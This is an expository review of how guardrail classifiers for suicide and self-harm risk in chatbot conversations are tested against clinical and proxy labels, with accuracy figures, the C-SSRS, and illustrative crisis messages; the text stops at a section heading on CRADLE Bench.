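# Evaluating multi-turn risk detection in conversational AI against clinical ground truth

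## Risk classifiers for chatbot conversations and the clinical judgements they are tested against

A guardrail classifier is a model, separate from a chatbot, that checks messages for signs of danger and can trigger a safety measure when it finds them. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to identify users who may be at risk of suicide or self-harm, or who may hurt someone else. Researchers test a classifier by comparing its labels with a reference standard, a set of judgements that they treat as correct. When clinicians supply those judgements, papers often call them clinical ground truth. The comparison is difficult because many classifiers label each message, while the danger may only become visible over a long conversation. A classifier can therefore label nearly every message correctly and still miss a person at risk.

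The number of people concerned is large but not known precisely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, and others attribute a figure of 1.2 million people a week to OpenAI, but its report does not state that figure. It is 0.15% of 800 million weekly users, a rounding of the "more than 800 million" in Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) uses a later count of 900 million users and arrives at 1.35 million. The percentage comes from a detection system, and OpenAI warns that it may change materially as the company's methods change.

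The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" (thoughts of suicide), but it does not define that phrase or name an instrument. It defines companion chatbots as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated interactions. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, expect that definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots too. Since January 2026, operators have had to refer users who express suicidal ideation to crisis services, and from July 2027 they must report each year how many referrals they issued. The statute's list of what the report contains does not include error rates, so an operator could file a complete report without disclosing how many people in danger its classifier had missed.

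A newer California law, signed in September 2026, leaves the measurement clause in place and adds duties towards children. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child must notify a linked parent or give the child direct access to a crisis line. An operator cannot base that determination solely on detecting the topic of suicide.

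### Where the classifier sits and what a flag triggers

Developers train a chatbot's language model to respond carefully to distress, and a guardrail classifier adds a second check. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes guardrails as lightweight classifiers that monitor a language model's inputs or outputs. An input classifier assigns the user's message a category such as "safe" or "self-harm", and other software acts on the result. Typical guardrails have 1 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Farinhas and colleagues consider reasoning models of 20 to 120 billion parameters too slow and costly for checking mental health conversations in real time.

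Operators decide what happens after a classifier flags a conversation. The mildest measures alter the conversation itself, by having the chatbot change its tone or display a crisis line number. In 2025, OpenAI also began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which the company says apply its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

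Other measures involve people outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the procedure for adults who have nominated a friend or relative. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then aims to review the case in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice that contains nothing from the chat. Parents can get alerts about a linked teenager's account. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a separate team that reviews threats against others and can ban accounts and refer imminent threats to law enforcement. At that time, the company did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, to protect users' privacy.

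The harm done by a mistake varies greatly between these measures. An unneeded crisis-line message is a small annoyance, although Farinhas and colleagues warn that needless escalation can make people less willing to disclose. An unneeded message to a relative reveals something private and cannot be taken back. An error rate that is tolerable for sending crisis-line messages may therefore be far too high for contacting relatives.

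### The current message and the conversation so far

The simplest classifiers receive only the current message. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter, built at the health company Verily and tested on isolated messages. Without the earlier messages, the filter cannot tell whether "I've made up my mind and I feel calmer now" concerns a job offer or suicide. The MindGuard classifiers receive the current message and the whole conversation before it. Both designs are message-level classifiers because they give one verdict per user message.

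Access to the history matters because earlier messages can change the meaning of later ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives this reason for training ChatGPT to connect an ordinary-looking request with earlier signs of distress. The company also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation into another for a limited time.

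Farinhas and colleagues take the conversation history into account but label each message separately, by whether it introduces risk signals that alter how the system should handle the interaction. If a user disclosed a suicide plan ten messages ago and now asks about the weather, the new message can count as safe under this definition, although the person may be in as much danger as before. Labels for individual messages can also miss cumulative risk, where a reader of the whole conversation sees danger although no single message would be flagged on its own. In that case, the test set may contain no positive label for the classifier to match.

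### Danger to the person, harm in the text, safety of the reply

Labels in papers on detecting suicide risk differ in what they describe. Some describe the danger to the user or others revealed by the user's words, some describe how harmful the text would be to readers, and some describe whether the chatbot's reply was safe.

The danger a writer is in can easily differ from the harm the text could do to readers. "I've found the dog a good home and written to everyone I needed to" would not harm readers, but a clinician would want to ask more, since people sometimes give away what they value and write farewells before a suicide attempt. An essay that glorifies suicide might harm readers even if its author is in no danger. Krishnan and colleagues make the same distinction between their dataset and a Korean collection of 452 items, calling the two measures "not interchangeable constructs". Experts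 graded the Korean items by how harmful the content was, on a scale from illegal to harmless, whereas a psychiatrist graded Krishnan and colleagues' posts by the risk of the person who wrote each one.

OpenAI's general moderation model, which checks text against a list of policy categories, flagged only 377 of the 900 crisis messages that Nelson and colleagues gave it. Part of this shortfall reflects a difference in purpose. The messages covered neglect, psychosis, eating disorders and substance misuse as well as suicide, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the moderation model does not cover all of these categories.

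Some evaluations judge the chatbot's replies rather than the user's risk. In OpenAI's 2025 evaluation, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, according to automated grading. Because the researchers selected the conversations for their difficulty and the grades concern the chatbot's conduct, this result does not measure how many people in danger a classifier would find among all users. OpenAI also reports 71–77% agreement among its clinicians, but they were judging whether replies were desirable, so the figure does not measure agreement about whether users were at risk.

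### How clinicians assess suicide risk

A clinician who assesses suicide risk asks whether the person intends to act, whether they have a plan and the means to carry it out, and what has happened before. The clinician also looks for anything that might stop the person, such as family or faith, and for signs that things are getting worse. Krishnan and colleagues stress that the same thought is more serious in some circumstances than in others, and that bereavement or intoxication can raise the risk too quickly for a scheduled reassessment to catch.

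The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) puts part of this assessment into a structured interview. According to Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, three American universities developed it for a 2007 study of treatments for depressed adolescents, and in 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration declared it the standard for measuring suicidal ideation and behaviour in clinical trials. Its scale of suicidal thoughts has five levels, which PhenX Toolkit's *Classification of Suicidal Ideation and Suicidal Behavior* defines in the following order:

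1. The person wishes to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up.
2. The person thinks about ending their life, but without a method, an intention or a plan.
3. The person has thought of a method, but has no worked-out plan and no intention of acting.
4. The person has some intention of acting, but no specific plan.
5. The person has worked out a plan at least in part, and has some intention of carrying it out.

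The interviewer records behaviour separately. An actual attempt is any potentially self-injurious act committed with at least some wish to die, even if no injury results. An attempt counts as interrupted if something or someone else stops the person, and as aborted if the person stops themselves. Preparatory acts, such as writing a farewell note, and self-injury without any wish to die each have their own category.

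The full form in County of Monterey's *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) Full Lifetime & Recent* also covers timing and intensity. It records thoughts separately for the worst period of the person's life and the past month, and behaviour separately for the person's lifetime and the past three months. Its questions cover how often the thoughts come, how long they last, whether the person can control them, what deters the person from acting and the reasons for the thoughts. The clinician then notes risk and protective factors and gives an overall rating of low, moderate or high, for which the form provides considerations but no formula. According to PhenX Toolkit, the person who administers the scale also makes the final judgement on whether ideation or behaviour is present.

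There is evidence that the levels reflect suicide risk. Posner, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, examined the scale in three studies with 673 participants in total. Scores were sensitive to change over time, and people who reported intent at the outset, with or without a plan, had higher odds of attempting suicide during the study. Among 124 adolescents who had already attempted suicide, the worst level of ideation they had ever reached predicted further attempts, while an older scale did not. These participants were patients who answered direct questions, whereas someone labelling a chat log has only what the user chose to write and often cannot fill in half the form.

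### The measures of accuracy

Nelson and colleagues tested the Verily filter on 1,800 simulated messages. Two licensed clinicians labelled the messages, half of them as crises.

| | Crisis, according to clinicians | No crisis, according to clinicians |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filter raised a flag | 891 | 7 |
| Filter raised no flag | 9 | 893 |
| Total | 900 | 900 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of risky cases that the classifier flags, here 891 of 900, or 0.990. Specificity is the share of safe cases that it does not flag, here 893 of 900, or 0.992. Precision, which clinicians call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are risky, here 891 of 898, or 0.992.

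Many classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Suppose two risky messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 catches one of the two risky messages and raises no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.3 catches both but also flags a safe message. OpenAI made this kind of adjustment in 2025, after finding that some harmful content had got through because a classifier underestimated its severity.

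The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen risky case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The five messages above form six pairs of one risky and one safe message. The risky message scores higher in five of these pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold may exist, but the operator may not have chosen it.

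Precision also depends on the base rate, the proportion of messages that are risky. Half of the Verily messages were crises, far more than in any real service, so Nelson and colleagues projected the result for a base rate of 2%. Among 10,000 messages, the filter would then flag 198 of the 200 crises and about 78 of the 9,800 safe messages, and its precision would fall from 0.992 to 0.716. OpenAI's moderation model would have a precision of 0.895 on the same projection because it raised only one false alarm in the test, but it missed more than half of the crises.

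Even 0.716 is probably too high, because the safe messages in the Verily set were about topics such as appointments and insurance, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis. On 794 human-written messages from an NVIDIA dataset, the filter's sensitivity held at 0.982 but its specificity dropped to 0.859. At a base rate of 2%, those values give a precision of about 0.12, or roughly seven false alarms for every crisis it correctly flags.

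## What a risk label stands for

Sensitivity, specificity and precision all measure agreement with a reference standard, so their meaning depends on what its labels record. If the labels record who joined a depression forum, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.99 identifies 99% of the forum members in the test data. Some of those members will be depressed and a few may be in danger, but the score does not measure how many.

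Psychologists distinguish construct validity from external validity, and a good score can mislead if either is missing. A label has construct validity if it captures what researchers want to measure, such as depression or suicide risk. Nobody can observe these directly, and Shani and Stade (2025) note in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* that depression has no single biological indicator. A result has external validity if it holds for people and settings outside the study. A study can have one kind of validity without the other. For example, interviews at one hospital may identify depression well, but a classifier trained on those patients' words may fail with teenagers who write to a chatbot.

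### Seven kinds of label

The table lists the main kinds of label in order of distance from the patient, starting with the most remote.

| Label | Where it comes from | What a perfect match would show about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Forum membership | The person joined or followed a mental health community | It recognises people who take part in such communities, whatever their reasons |
| Self-declared diagnosis | The person wrote that they have a diagnosis | It recognises people who announce a diagnosis |
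| Crowd judgement of text | Readers without clinical training judged the words | It reads distress as lay readers do |
| Clinician judgement of text | Clinicians judged the words without meeting the person | It reads the text as those clinicians do |
| Questionnaire score | The person answered a standard set of questions | It infers from the text how the person would answer |
| Clinical interview | A clinician questioned the person | It infers from the text what the clinician would find |
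| Later outcome | Records or follow-up show what the person did | It forecasts behaviour |

Forum membership and self-declared diagnosis are proxy labels, meaning that researchers infer a person's condition from a sign that is easy to observe. De Choudhury (2025), in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, explains that proxies are appealing because recruiting patients takes time and raises privacy concerns, whereas anyone can collect proxies without contacting the people concerned. However, researchers cannot be sure who those people are. Followers of a schizophrenia charity include carers and psychiatrists, and someone who announces a diagnosis may have diagnosed themselves. Shani and Stade cite evidence that people's own reports of a past depression diagnosis agree only modestly with diagnostic interviews.

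Judgements of text come closer to what a guardrail classifier needs, because they can apply to a particular message. They are also a common source of "clinical ground truth" for chatbots. Licensed clinicians labelled the Verily messages, and a psychiatrist graded the posts in *Beyond the Flag*. The psychiatrist saw only the posts, and the simulated Verily messages did not come from real patients. A classifier that matched such labels perfectly could do the clinicians' labelling for them, but the labels might still be wrong about the person, and other clinicians might have labelled the same text differently.

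Questionnaires base the label on the person's own answers. Shani and Stade accept well-tested ones, such as the nine-question depression form PHQ-9, as an alternative to interviews, but they warn that answers depend on the person's insight and that depression forms may pick up general distress or anxiety instead. The PHQ-9 was also designed for primary care, and it has low specificity and precision in specialist mental health clinics. The choice of form matters even more for suicide, because the shorter PHQ-8 omits the question about suicidal thoughts. A classifier could match PHQ-8 scores perfectly without anyone learning whether it detects suicidal thoughts.

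A structured interview by a clinician is the usual gold standard for a diagnosis, but it covers only one point in time. Shani and Stade point out that people's symptoms can cross a diagnostic threshold in either direction from one week to the next. A diagnosis made in March is therefore weak evidence of whether a message written in June came from a person in crisis.

Some later outcomes are proxies too, even though they record something that happened. De Choudhury describes a classifier that predicted which members of Reddit mental health communities would later express suicidal thoughts, with 81% accuracy compared with 50% by chance. The outcome in that study was something people wrote online, not a suicide attempt or death.

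### A test of proxy labels on diagnosed patients

*Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum et al., 2019) tested whether classifiers trained on proxy labels work on patients. The study focused on schizophrenia and used methods from earlier papers to assemble three groups of Twitter users. The first was 861 followers of a schizophrenia support organisation, and the second was 412 people who had written something like "I have been diagnosed with schizophrenia". To form a third, more reliable group, two psychiatrists read such statements from 635 people, along with the ten posts before and after each one, and kept the 153 people whose statements they considered genuine.

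For each group, the researchers found control users with similar numbers of posts and followers. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the group from its controls using words, short phrases and psychological word categories.

Clinicians had diagnosed the 88 patients, aged 15 to 35, by examination and structured interview. The patients and 55 healthy controls shared their Facebook or Twitter archives. Ernala and colleagues trained a fourth classifier on about 80% of these people and tested all four on the remaining 20 patients and nine controls. The table compares this test with cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train a classifier on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. The last two columns convert the published rates into numbers of people.

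| Training label | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on the patient test | Patients flagged, of 20 | Healthy controls flagged, of 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Follows a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Declares a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Declares a diagnosis that psychiatrists found genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Has a clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The classifier trained on followers did best in cross-validation but worst on patients. Its AUROC of 0.20 is far below chance, which means it tended to score healthy people higher than patients. The classifier trained on checked declarations found 15 of the 20 patients, one more than the classifier trained on patients. It also flagged eight of the nine healthy people, but anyone who saw only its sensitivity would prefer it.

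The words the classifiers relied on help explain these failures. For the follower classifier, "mental health", "help", "illness" and "thanks" were strong signs of schizophrenia, while swear words were signs of its absence. That fits people who discuss mental health in public, but many patients did not write that way. The classifiers missed one patient who swore a great deal and another who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies. Ernala and colleagues conclude that the proxy classifiers had learned the language of people who open up about schizophrenia and seek support on Twitter. Cross-validation could not expose this failure of construct validity because the test labels came from the same proxy.

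The psychiatrists' checks did not solve the problem. The psychiatrists agreed closely on which declarations were genuine, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81 excluding the "maybe" cases, but they had no access to anyone's clinical history. Checking also could not change who was in the sample, since everyone whose posts they read had chosen to announce a diagnosis in public.

Some of the drop in performance may have causes other than the labels. The proxy data came entirely from Twitter, while 99% of the posts in the patient data came from Facebook, so the proxy classifiers were tested on a new platform as well as new people. The researchers found the language of the two platforms similar on average, but that is a coarse check. The patient-trained classifier may even have benefited from the mix of platforms, because 73 of the 88 patients supplied Facebook data, compared with 32 of the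 55 controls, and any trace of the platform would have helped to identify patients. With only 29 people in the test, the difference between 0.38 and 0.51 could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 0.95 to 0.20 is much less likely to be.

A similar gap appeared in *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026), a study of people who said they had ADHD or autism. Its baseline system used one model to pick out relevant tweets and another to identify symptoms of depression in them. On test data like its training data, the symptom classifier had a macro-F1 of about 0.9. (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and macro-F1 averages it over the categories.) On the study's target tweets, the relevance filter passed almost every tweet, and the symptom classifier found symptoms of depression in sports banter with high confidence. It had been trained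 only on sentences that contained symptoms, with no examples of ordinary talk. Most messages to a general-purpose chatbot are ordinary talk, so a guardrail classifier with the same gap in its training would raise frequent false alarms.

### Finding diagnosed users by text pattern

Self-declared diagnoses remain attractive because software can find them in very large numbers. eRisk, a series of early-detection competitions, began with such labels. Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018) used them to build *SMHD*, a dataset of Reddit users with one or more of nine conditions, including depression, schizophrenia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Their software searched for phrases that report a diagnosis, such as "I was officially diagnosed with", within 40 characters of a condition's name or a synonym, slang term or common misspelling for it. It excluded users who matched a negative pattern,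 such as "I was never clinically diagnosed", and those with fewer than 50 posts on other topics.

Cohan and colleagues removed every post that appeared in a mental health forum or used a mental health term, so that classifiers had to rely on the users' conversations about other things. Each control user had posted in at least one of the same forums as their matched diagnosed user, had written between half and twice as many posts, and had never used a mental health term. The main dataset contains 20,406 diagnosed users and 335,952 controls, with posts from 2006 to 2017.

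To check the patterns, the researchers read 900 matching posts, 100 for each condition. On average, 95.8% reported a diagnosis of the matched condition, with a low of 90% for anxiety. Most errors came from sentences that named two conditions, such as "My doctor diagnosed me with depression, and I also have an anxiety problem." Nobody examined the users, so the 95.8% figure measures how well the software finds declarations and not how many of them are true.

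The controls' status is uncertain in a similar way, because the selection rule does not separate users who are well from those who are ill but never mention mental health. The labels also apply to people rather than posts. If someone reported a diagnosis of depression in 2015, their 2009 post about football has the same label as a post they wrote during a crisis. SMHD can therefore support research on how people who report a diagnosis write in general, but it has no labels for when a chatbot should respond.

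### Labels and the language that matches them

*The Divergence Hypothesis* (Hassan, 2026) examined what kind of language helps a classifier match proxy labels and human judgements of distress. The study used 12,906 English posts in four datasets, two from Reddit and two from Twitter. Human annotators had labelled one dataset from each platform by whether the writer seemed stressed or distressed. The other two had proxy labels. In the proxy-labelled Twitter set, every post by someone who had declared a diagnosis counted as positive, though Hassan acknowledges that such people do not express distress in every post.

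Hassan trained simple classifiers on separate features of the text. Word features were short strings of letters, which capture vocabulary. Style features included sentence rhythm, punctuation, negation and the frequency of broad word categories. Adding the word features to the style features lowered macro-F1 on the human-labelled posts by 0.072 on average, from 0.739 to 0.679 on Reddit and from 0.701 to 0.617 on Twitter. On the proxy-labelled posts, it raised macro-F1 by 0.020 on average. Vocabulary apparently helps a classifier match proxy labels but can make it worse at matching human judgments.

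The average for proxy labels combines opposite results from the two platforms. Adding word features raised the score from 0.504 to 0.567 on the proxy-labelled tweets but lowered it from 0.681 to 0.658 on the proxy-labelled Reddit posts, so the contrast with human labels comes from Twitter. The contrast is fairly clear there, where style features alone beat word features alone by 0.040 under human labels and trailed them by 0.018 under proxy labels. However, stress keywords were removed from the human-labelled tweets, which may have put the word features at a disadvantage. A permutation test of the overall pattern gave a p-value of 0.092, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Hassan also does not claim that clinicians labelled the tweets, so the result concerns perceived distress and does not show which features would match clinical judgement.

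If the pattern holds, a guardrail classifier trained on proxy labels may respond to the names of conditions and the vocabulary of support groups. It could then flag a student writing an essay about depression and miss a user who is preparing for suicide but mentions only finding the dog a good home and writing to everyone.

### How often datasets use clinical instruments

Descriptions of datasets from outside social media often name no diagnostic manual, scale or questionnaire, even though many of the datasets come from clinics. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 text datasets published between 2004 and 2025, including interview transcripts, health records, therapy messages and suicide notes. Of the 48 entries in its overview, 18 name a diagnostic manual or a clinician-administered scale, seven name only self-report questionnaires,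 and 23 name none of these.

Even these numbers make the field look slightly better than it is. One collection of posts from an Arabic psychological forum counts among the 18 because it names the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, but its labels come from self-disclosure and from annotators who read the posts. Four of the 23 entries give only a statistic for agreement between annotators, which measures consistency but does not show what the annotators were asked to judge. Puspo and colleagues also report that most papers do not explain why they chose a particular instrument.

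The overview's entries on suicide have weaker clinical grounding than those on other subjects. Only two of the dozen or so list a clinician-administered scale, and both list the Hamilton scale for depression. One of the two also lists the Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation, a questionnaire. It is the only suicide-specific instrument in the overview, which does not include the C-SSRS.

### How well clinicians predict suicide

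A sceptic can object that clinicians are poor at predicting suicide, which would weaken the natural conclusion that researchers should replace proxies with clinicians wherever they can. If clinicians' judgements are only slightly better than chance, a classifier that matches them perfectly will also predict suicide only slightly better than chance.

Substantial evidence supports this objection. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research, with 3,428 estimates of how well some factor predicted later suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and had not improved over the 50 years. However, most of these studies tested factors one at a time, and they lasted nearly ten years on average. A clinician reading a conversation weighs many signs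 together and is usually concerned with the next hours or days.

*Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,818 people who attended a Boston emergency department with psychiatric problems. The treating clinicians estimated how likely each patient was to attempt suicide within one month and within six. A model based on the clinicians' answers had an AUROC of 0.67 for attempts within one month and 0.60 within six. Patients' answers to a questionnaire that took about 25 minutes predicted attempts better, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.77. Clinicians who treat a patient therefore do not necessarily forecast risk better than a questionnaire. Nock and colleagues suggest this is partly because people often disclose sensitive matters more readily to a computer than to a clinician.

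The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who had to estimate the chance of an attempt without treatment, when many patients presumably received it. If a clinician recognised that someone was in great danger and arranged care that prevented an attempt, the study counted the high estimate as a mistake. About 39% of participants also missed the one-month follow-up survey and 33% missed the six-month survey, although the researchers used medical records and statistical weights to compensate.

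Other studies have found similar results. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues in which clinicians identified only 31% of the people who later harmed themselves, with a specificity of 0.85. It also cites a study by Randall and colleagues in which clinicians' predictions had an AUROC of 0.73 for suicide attempts but 0.55 (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.73) for deaths.

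Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, compared clinicians with statistical methods across 102 prediction models and 106,902 suicides. They used the odds ratio, the odds of suicide in the group rated high-risk divided by the odds in the group rated lower-risk. It was 4.7 for clinical judgement and 11.6 for machine learning, but the estimates were too uncertain for the difference to be statistically significant. Across all methods, the high-risk groups contained 44% of the people who died by suicide. In the studies that followed a whole cohort, only 2.8% of the people rated high-risk died by suicide.

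Better algorithms have not removed the difficulty. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies and found precision between 6% and 17%. They consider the algorithms too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. The main obstacle is the low base rate, which they illustrate with a hypothetical algorithm that has a positive likelihood ratio of 10. This ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. A ratio of 10 means that a flag is ten times as common among people who will have the outcome as among those who will not, and that being flagged multiplies a person's odds of the outcome by ten.

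In the general population, about 0.01% of people die by suicide in a year, or odds of roughly 1 to 10,000. A flag raises those odds tenfold, to about 1 to 1,000, for a precision of 0.1%. Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, about 2% die by suicide within a year, and the same flag has a precision of 17%. About 16% of that group harm themselves again, and for that outcome precision reaches 66%. Users of a general-purpose chatbot are far more like the general population than like discharged patients. Even with an algorithm this good, a flag that meant "this person will die by suicide within a year" would be wrong for about 999 in 1,000 flagged users.

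Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, they examined 167 models and identified five that performed well on data from outside the original study. They argue that services with limited resources have to assess risk somehow, and that the alternative to a model is a clinician's unaided judgement. But only 14 of the 167 models had been tested on outside data, and 27 of the 29 tests had a high risk of bias. The review supports further work on a few models for defined groups of patients, but it does not show that either clinicians' or algorithms' assessments can serve as ground truth about who will die.

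### A label for the response that a message calls for

The objection rules out reading a risk label as a forecast of suicide, but a label can instead record that a message calls for a response. A doctor who sends a patient with chest pain for tests is not predicting a heart attack, and the decision can be right even if the tests find nothing. Similarly, if a user writes "I've finished the letters and I won't be here on Monday", a clinician can judge that someone should ask about suicide now, and that judgement will not become wrong because of what happens on Monday.

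The two interpretations differ most when help works. Suppose the chatbot asks this user directly, the user calls a crisis line and no attempt follows. The flag correctly identified a need for a response, but an evaluation based on later outcomes would count it as a false alarm, and so penalise the classifier in the cases where it helped most.

Advice on clinical care has moved in a similar direction. Spittal and colleagues recommend that hospitals assess and respond to the needs of every patient they treat for self-harm, regardless of predicted risk. Seyedsalehi and colleagues report that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against using prediction models for repeat self-harm, though they note that its evidence review included only two studies. A chatbot operator cannot simply copy this approach, because a hospital already knows that these patients have harmed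 themselves, while the operator first has to find the people who need help among millions of users. The operator still needs a classifier, but one that recognises a need expressed in the conversation.

Forecasts still matter to the argument, because clinicians respond to talk of a plan partly out of a belief that people with plans are in more danger. If such talk had no connection with later attempts, there would be much less reason to treat it as urgent. But the connection does not have to be strong enough to predict an individual's death. An odds ratio of 4.7 is useless for identifying who will die, yet it may still justify asking a question, since asking takes little effort and missing a crisis can lead to a death.

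Under this interpretation, dataset builders have to ask annotators what response a message needs, since "Is this person at risk?" prompts them to make a forecast. They also have to specify the response, because a single "risky" label can't settle every decision when a message may justify a gentle question or a crisis line number but not a call to a relative. The MindGuard labels partly meet these requirements, as they depend on whether a message should change how the system handles the conversation.

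Researchers can check a forecast against what later happens, but to check a label that marks the need for a response, they depend on clinical guidance and on whether independent clinicians reach the same judgement. A classifier could match every clinician's label and still trigger a message that helps nobody. A trial of the response could test whether it helps.

An operator also cannot use one kind of label as evidence for the other. The duty to act in California's 2026 law depends on a "credible and imminent threat", which concerns what is about to happen. A company that tested its classifier only on whether messages called for a supportive response would not know how accurately it identifies such a threat.

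## Mention of suicide, current crisis and degree of severity

Papers use the phrase "suicide detection" for at least three tasks. In topic detection, a classifier decides whether a text concerns suicide. In crisis recognition, it decides whether the writer is in danger now. In severity grading, it places the writer's risk on an ordered scale, for example from a wish to be dead to a plan with a date. An operator choosing between showing a crisis line number and contacting a relative needs to know whether the writer is in danger now and how severe the risk is. A good score on "suicide detection" may show only that the classifier recognises the topic.

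A yes-or-no label can leave it unclear which task a classifier has learned. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) sorts texts into "suicidal ideation" and "non-suicidal content", and neither label clearly fits a text in which someone describes an attempt they survived ten years ago.

### Five messages that separate the tasks

| Message | Is it about suicide? | Is the writer in danger now? | How severe is the writer's risk? |
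|---|---|---|---|
| "I tried to kill myself at nineteen, and my therapist and I are finally talking about it." | Yes | Nothing here suggests it | Serious in the past, unknown today |
| "My friend keeps saying she wants to die. What should I do?" | Yes | No, but the friend may be | No sign of risk |
| "Correcting my boss in that meeting was career suicide." | No | No | No sign of risk |
| "I wish I could fall asleep and not wake up." | Yes | Possibly, and someone should ask | Low end of the scale |
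| "I'm going to end my life on Friday. I've planned all of it." | Yes | Yes | High end of the scale |

A filter that searched for the word "suicide" would flag only the remark about the boss.

A past attempt raises a person's long-term risk, but someone who recounts it in therapy may be safe today. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) lets annotators of simulated therapy conversations label a message as a "safe disclosure" or as a present or emerging risk, taking into account everything said up to that point.

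Other datasets do not distinguish past from present. *Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao et al., 2026) examines a dataset of notes from 697 hospital stays, in which an annotator labelled passages for suicidal thoughts and attempts. The labels do not record when something happened. Of 897 passages labelled as showing suicidal thoughts, software found wording that refers to the past in 27.8%. The software could not always tell what this wording referred to, so some of these patients may have had current thoughts as well as a long history. Garg and colleagues expect classifiers trained on such labels to flag too many historical mentions, but they did not train one to test this.

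The message about a friend shows no risk to the writer, but it needs a careful answer because another person may be in danger. A label for the writer's risk is therefore not enough to decide whether the chatbot should respond.

Figurative language causes both false positives and false negatives. The coding rules in *Detecting potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content on twitter* (2021) count "career suicide", jokes and exaggeration as off-topic, along with any thought whose authenticity is very unclear. This rule is reasonable for research on what Twitter users read about suicide, but a guardrail classifier that used it would miss real disclosures disguised as jokes. *Two-Stage Voting* treats metaphor and sarcasm as common ways to express suicidal thoughts indirectly. *FigSIM* (2026), a dataset of memes about suicide, labels metaphor, puns and irony separately from severity,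 so a meme can be labelled both ironic and serious.

### The Verily messages

The dataset that Nelson and colleagues built at Verily mostly tests whether a filter can tell a crisis from routine health administration. Language models wrote the messages. The crisis half has 100 messages for each of eight kinds of crisis, including suicide, and 100 that mix several. About 91% of the crisis messages state the risk directly, as in "I want to kill myself", and 8.6% use slang or masked language. The median message in the whole dataset is 12 words long.

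None of the 18 kinds of safe message concerns suicide, so the dataset contains few, if any, safe messages like the ones about the past attempt, the friend or the boss. A filter that flagged every mention of suicide could do very well on this dataset. The easy contrast between safe messages and the rest also helps explain why the two clinicians agreed almost perfectly (0.99 after correcting for chance).

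Even so, the general-purpose guardrails missed many messages about suicide. Of 126 messages that the clinicians labelled as suicide, the Verily filter missed three, NVIDIA's NeMo guardrail 30 and OpenAI's moderation model 41. OpenAI's model is supposed to cover suicide, so its narrower purpose does not explain these misses. Across all crisis types, NVIDIA's guardrail had a sensitivity of 0.759 and a specificity of 0.756, with 220 false alarms on routine messages.

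The NVIDIA dataset focuses on suicide and self-harm, so its safe messages are probably closer to those topics, which may partly explain why the Verily filter raised more false alarms on it. People also found its safe and unsafe messages harder to tell apart. Two clinicians who reviewed the messages changed 55 of the 794 original labels, 26 from safe to unsafe and 29 the other way.

### Past and ongoing crises in CRADLE Bench

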